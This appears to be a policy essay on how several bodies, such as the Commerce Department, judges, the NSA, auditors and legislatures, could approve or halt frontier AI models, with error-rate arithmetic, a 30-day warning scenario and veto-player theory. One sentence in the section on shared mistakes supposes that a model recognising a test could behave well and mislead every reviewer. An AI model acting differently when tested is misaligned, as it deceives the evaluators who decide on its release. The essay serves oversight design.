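Reviewers can also vote. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) finds that a committee should require more votes to approve a project when more of the projects it reviews are bad. In the example, requiring two approvals out of three leads to fewer false approvals and fewer false refusals than using a single reviewer. It also works better than requiring both of two reviewers to approve, unless a false approval is more than about 48 times as bad as a false refusal. The disadvantage is that three separate teams have to examine every model.

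### Combining powers to halt

Many American proposals give several bodies a role in halting a model rather than approving it. Requiring the bodies to agree therefore makes it easier for the model to stay in use, because one lenient body can prevent a halt. If any one body can halt the model alone, it stays in use only if they all allow it, as in a hierarchy.

Anthropic's draft bill requires an outside evaluator, the Commerce Department and a judge to agree before a model is blocked. If each independently missed 20% of dangerous models, 49% would stay in use (1-0.8^3). If each also wrongly flagged 10% of safe models, only one safe model in 1,000 would be blocked (0.1^3). Only Commerce could apply to the judge, as Baker Botts notes, so no other federal agency could correct a miss. The real error rates are unknown, but the structure favours avoiding mistaken blocks over catching dangerous models.

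State governments could add reviewers with separate powers. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws less strict than its own rules. That would leave room for a state to halt a model that federal officials had allowed. It would also mean more governments could block a developer, so states should be able to use this power only under narrow conditions.

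### When reviewers share a mistake

These calculations assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that both rely on the same test report, which makes 20% of dangerous models look safe and 10% of safe models look dangerous. Any error in the report then misleads both reviewers, so requiring both to approve lets through 20% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones, the same as a single reviewer would.

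A second reviewer can even do harm. Both reviewers might miss the same dangers because they aren't evident from the report, while each independently refuses 10% of safe models for other reasons, such as fear of criticism. In that case, requiring both to approve still lets through 20% of dangerous models, but reduces the share of safe models approved from 90% to 81%.

Reviewers of an AI system are likely to rely on the same evidence because developers design most of the tests and keep the records. A model that recognises a test and behaves well could mislead all of them. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that senators negotiating a bill disagree about who should run the safety tests. Who runs the tests may matter more than how many officials read the results, because the tester supplies the evidence for every later decision.

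Asterisk suggests that Congress could fund a technical-assistance network, based at the Federal Trade Commission, for state attorneys general, state regulators and courts. This would help bodies that can't afford their own scientists, but they might all share the network's blind spots. A common set of tests makes verifiers easier to compare but has the same drawback, so each reviewer also needs some evidence of its own, such as raw logs, staff interviews or tests it designed itself.

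Reviewers can have the same incentive to be lenient, just as they can rely on the same report. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). Two auditors who both hope for more work may be lenient in the same way, even if they run different tests. An expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommends that California consider assigning auditors itself, which would weaken that pressure.

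Asking reviewers different questions is another way to avoid shared mistakes. Caputo describes a judge who checks whether an agency considered the whole record. That judge might notice that the agency ignored a worrying test, which a second scientist who read only the summary would miss. But neither would find a danger that nobody had tested for.

Knowing that someone else will check can also make a reviewer less strict. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, this is sensible, because a hierarchy otherwise rejects too many good projects. It becomes dangerous if both reviewers rely too much on each other. If each relaxed enough to pass 45% of dangerous AI models, the two together would let through about 20%, no better than one careful reviewer.

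### A warning 30 days before release

In this example, an American developer plans to release a model to the public in 30 days, running it on its own servers and keeping the weights private. An outside evaluator reports that the model has crossed a critical cyber threshold, which here means it can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and exploit them without human help. The developer disputes the finding. Day 0 in the table is the day of the evaluator's report.

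| Who could act | Power | Earliest action | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety committee | Can stop the release if company rules allow, as at OpenAI | Day 0 | Internal test records, if managers share them |
| Commerce secretary | Can try an export-control letter now; could issue a stop order under the FRONTIER Act | Day 0 | The evaluator's report and any intelligence |
| Federal judge | Could suspend the model under Anthropic's draft, if Commerce applied | Within hours of an application | Filings from Commerce and perhaps the developer |
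| Homeland Security secretary | Could order a shutdown under the AI Kill Switch Act | After an incident | Reports of the incident |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Could require changes under a proposed review law | Up to day 30, or day 60 with an extension | Its own tests and the developer's records |
| Independent licensing agency | Would keep the model off the market until it approved; no such US agency exists | Already in force on day 0; testing could take months | The developer's application and the agency's tests |
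| Congress | Could pass a law, subject to the president's veto | Probably weeks or months | Hearings and confidential briefings |
| Citizens' assembly | Could set a threshold beforehand for others to apply | Too late if it starts on day 0 | Evidence that members can see |

At present, only the developer and the commerce secretary have a realistic way to stop the release quickly. Tam notes in *United States* that federal proposals for audits, pre-deployment reviews and shutdowns have not become law. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, but neither state's law, nor California's, provides a veto over a model that has done badly in a test. The European Commission could restrict the model in Europe but couldn't stop an American release.

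The NSA's role would come from the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to let the agency examine covered models before their first release and after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days and could take another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

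If the developer gave the NSA access on day 0, the first review period would end on the planned release date. An agency without enough staff would have to extend the review, rush it or allow the release. Deadlines put similar pressure on the FDA's drug reviewers. Gottheimer argues that outside testing groups lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. That supports including the NSA, but not making it the only reviewer. The agency also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it may want such a model for its own work.

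Homeland Security's proposed power would apply only after an incident, as TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* explains, so a bad test result would probably not trigger it. The department could still use the month to check that the developer can shut the model down. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that a company without that ability could face fines of up to $2 million a day. Newsom's panel also wants developers to show that they can shut a model down in an emergency.

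An order not to launch does the developer little harm before the planned release on day 30, so a judge would have time to hear both sides and experts could begin their own tests. However, staff may already be using the model, and someone could steal its weights long before the launch. An order on day 0 should therefore cover security and risky internal use as well as the release.

### A hold, a hearing, a finding and a vote

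If several reviewers acted in sequence, the executive could respond quickly without making the whole decision. In one version, the commerce secretary could impose a hold for up to a week, and a judge would then decide whether it should continue. Independent experts would report within six weeks of the first warning, and any longer hold would need a vote by the legislature. These periods are suggestions, since no study has established the best ones.

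Current proposals contain parts of this sequence. Under the plan from Newsom's panel, licensed auditors would test models, and state officials could order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. The Senate plan includes a court challenge, and the FRONTIER Act includes time limits. All of them need clearer rules on when a decision passes to someone independent.

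Suppose that in the 30-day case the secretary imposes a hold on day 1 and a judge extends it on day 8. If the experts began their six weeks of testing on day 0, they would report by day 42 and delay the release by 12 days. If they waited for the judge's ruling, they would report by day 50 and delay it by 20 days. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) observe that requiring approvals one after another can cause the longest delays. The experts should therefore start work at once, even though their finding takes effect only later.

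The sequence has the same weakness as Anthropic's draft, because a dangerous model gets out if any one of the secretary, the judge or the experts lets it through. One remedy is to ask the secretary and judge an easier question, whether there is enough reason to hold the model while experts test it, rather than whether it is dangerous. Suppose the secretary and judge each missed 5% of dangerous models, and the experts missed 20%. About 28% of dangerous models would then get out, compared with 49% if all three missed 20%. But more safe models would have to wait a few weeks.

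That is still worse than the 20% the experts would miss if the law simply required their approval. In *Imperfect Alternatives* (1994), the legal scholar Neil Komesar argues that an institution's failings don't justify choosing an alternative until we have examined the alternative's failings too. A fair comparison also has to count the safe models that each arrangement blocks.

If the secretary and judge each held 30% of safe models and the experts refused 10%, the sequence would end up blocking less than 1% of safe models, compared with 10% if the experts alone decided. Out of 1,000 models, it would allow about 86 more safe ones and about 4 more dangerous ones. Leaving aside the delays, requiring expert approval would be better if a false approval were more than about 22 times as bad as a false refusal. That seems likely for publishing dangerous weights, but less likely for a limited release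 on the developer's own servers.

The legislative vote is the least convincing stage. If legislators fail to vote, the block ends, and the developer can release a model that experts have just found dangerous. When the block covers only one company's model, letting a judge renew it after a fresh expert finding would be safer. Ackerman's rising majorities would make the problem worse, because a small minority could then force a release.

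### Deadlock, blame and waiting

In *Veto Players*, the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as anyone whose agreement is needed to change a policy. He argues that policies become harder to change when there are more veto players or when their aims are further apart. If AI reviewers deadlocked, the default would stand. Their disagreement would keep a model off the market if they had to agree to release it, but would keep it in use if they had to agree to halt it.

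Extra reviewers add little protection if they all want the same thing. The three officials involved in an order under the AI Kill Switch Act all answer to the president, so they would usually act more like one reviewer than three. Reviewers with very different aims are a stronger check but are more likely to reach no decision. The US Federal Election Commission has six seats, of which one party can hold at most three, and needs four votes to act. When it splits evenly, it usually takes no enforcement action.

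A deadlock may keep dangerous models off the market, but a body that blocks too much may lose its powers. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) studied institutions such as upper houses of parliament and found that those with restrictive vetoes were more likely to be weakened or abolished, unless their political make-up consistently matched that of the other chamber. Denmark, for example, abolished its upper house in 1953. Although an AI reviewer differs from a chamber of parliament, one that refused nearly every model would probably face similar pressure.

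Deadlock could also prevent Congress from setting up the sequence. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate. He expects a veto-proof majority to be much harder to assemble, unless supporters weaken the bill until it does little. He suggests starting with measures that already have wide support and attaching them to bills that Congress has to pass anyway. Incident reporting and a tested ability to shut models down may therefore arrive years before a full set of reviewers.

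Several reviewers can also make it harder to know whom to blame. A secretary can approve a weak case for a hold because a judge will check it, the judge can defer to the experts, and the experts can say they only gave advice. Each reviewer should have to publish an answer to a separate question, with the dangerous details removed. The secretary would explain why the danger was urgent, the judge whether the evidence justified a hold, and the experts what the model could do. If the decision went wrong, the public could see whose answer had been mistaken.

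Reviewers may also wait for one another. The US Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general later found that in June 2015 the agency had the authority and enough information to issue an emergency order over lead in the drinking water of Flint, Michigan. The agency did not issue one until January 2016, partly because officials thought the state's actions prevented them from stepping in. Similarly, before the attack on Hugging Face, different teams inside OpenAI each saw only part of the problem.

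A deadline can automatically pass a decision to another reviewer, as in the whistleblower bill that would let workers go to court after 180 days. Asterisk warns that a hostile department could still issue a rushed or badly reasoned decision just before the deadline. But the department would then have to put its position on record. For AI, a similar rule could let a state attorney general or registered evaluator go to the judge if the secretary had not acted within three days of a warning.

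A harder problem, raised in Komesar's work, is that people take part in a decision only if they have enough at stake to justify the effort. A developer will send lawyers and engineers to every stage, while each member of the public has little reason to attend any. Adding stages may just give the developer more chances to win. One answer would be a publicly funded advocate who follows the case from the first hold to the last renewal, sees the same evidence as the developer, and can appeal when a reviewer approves the model.
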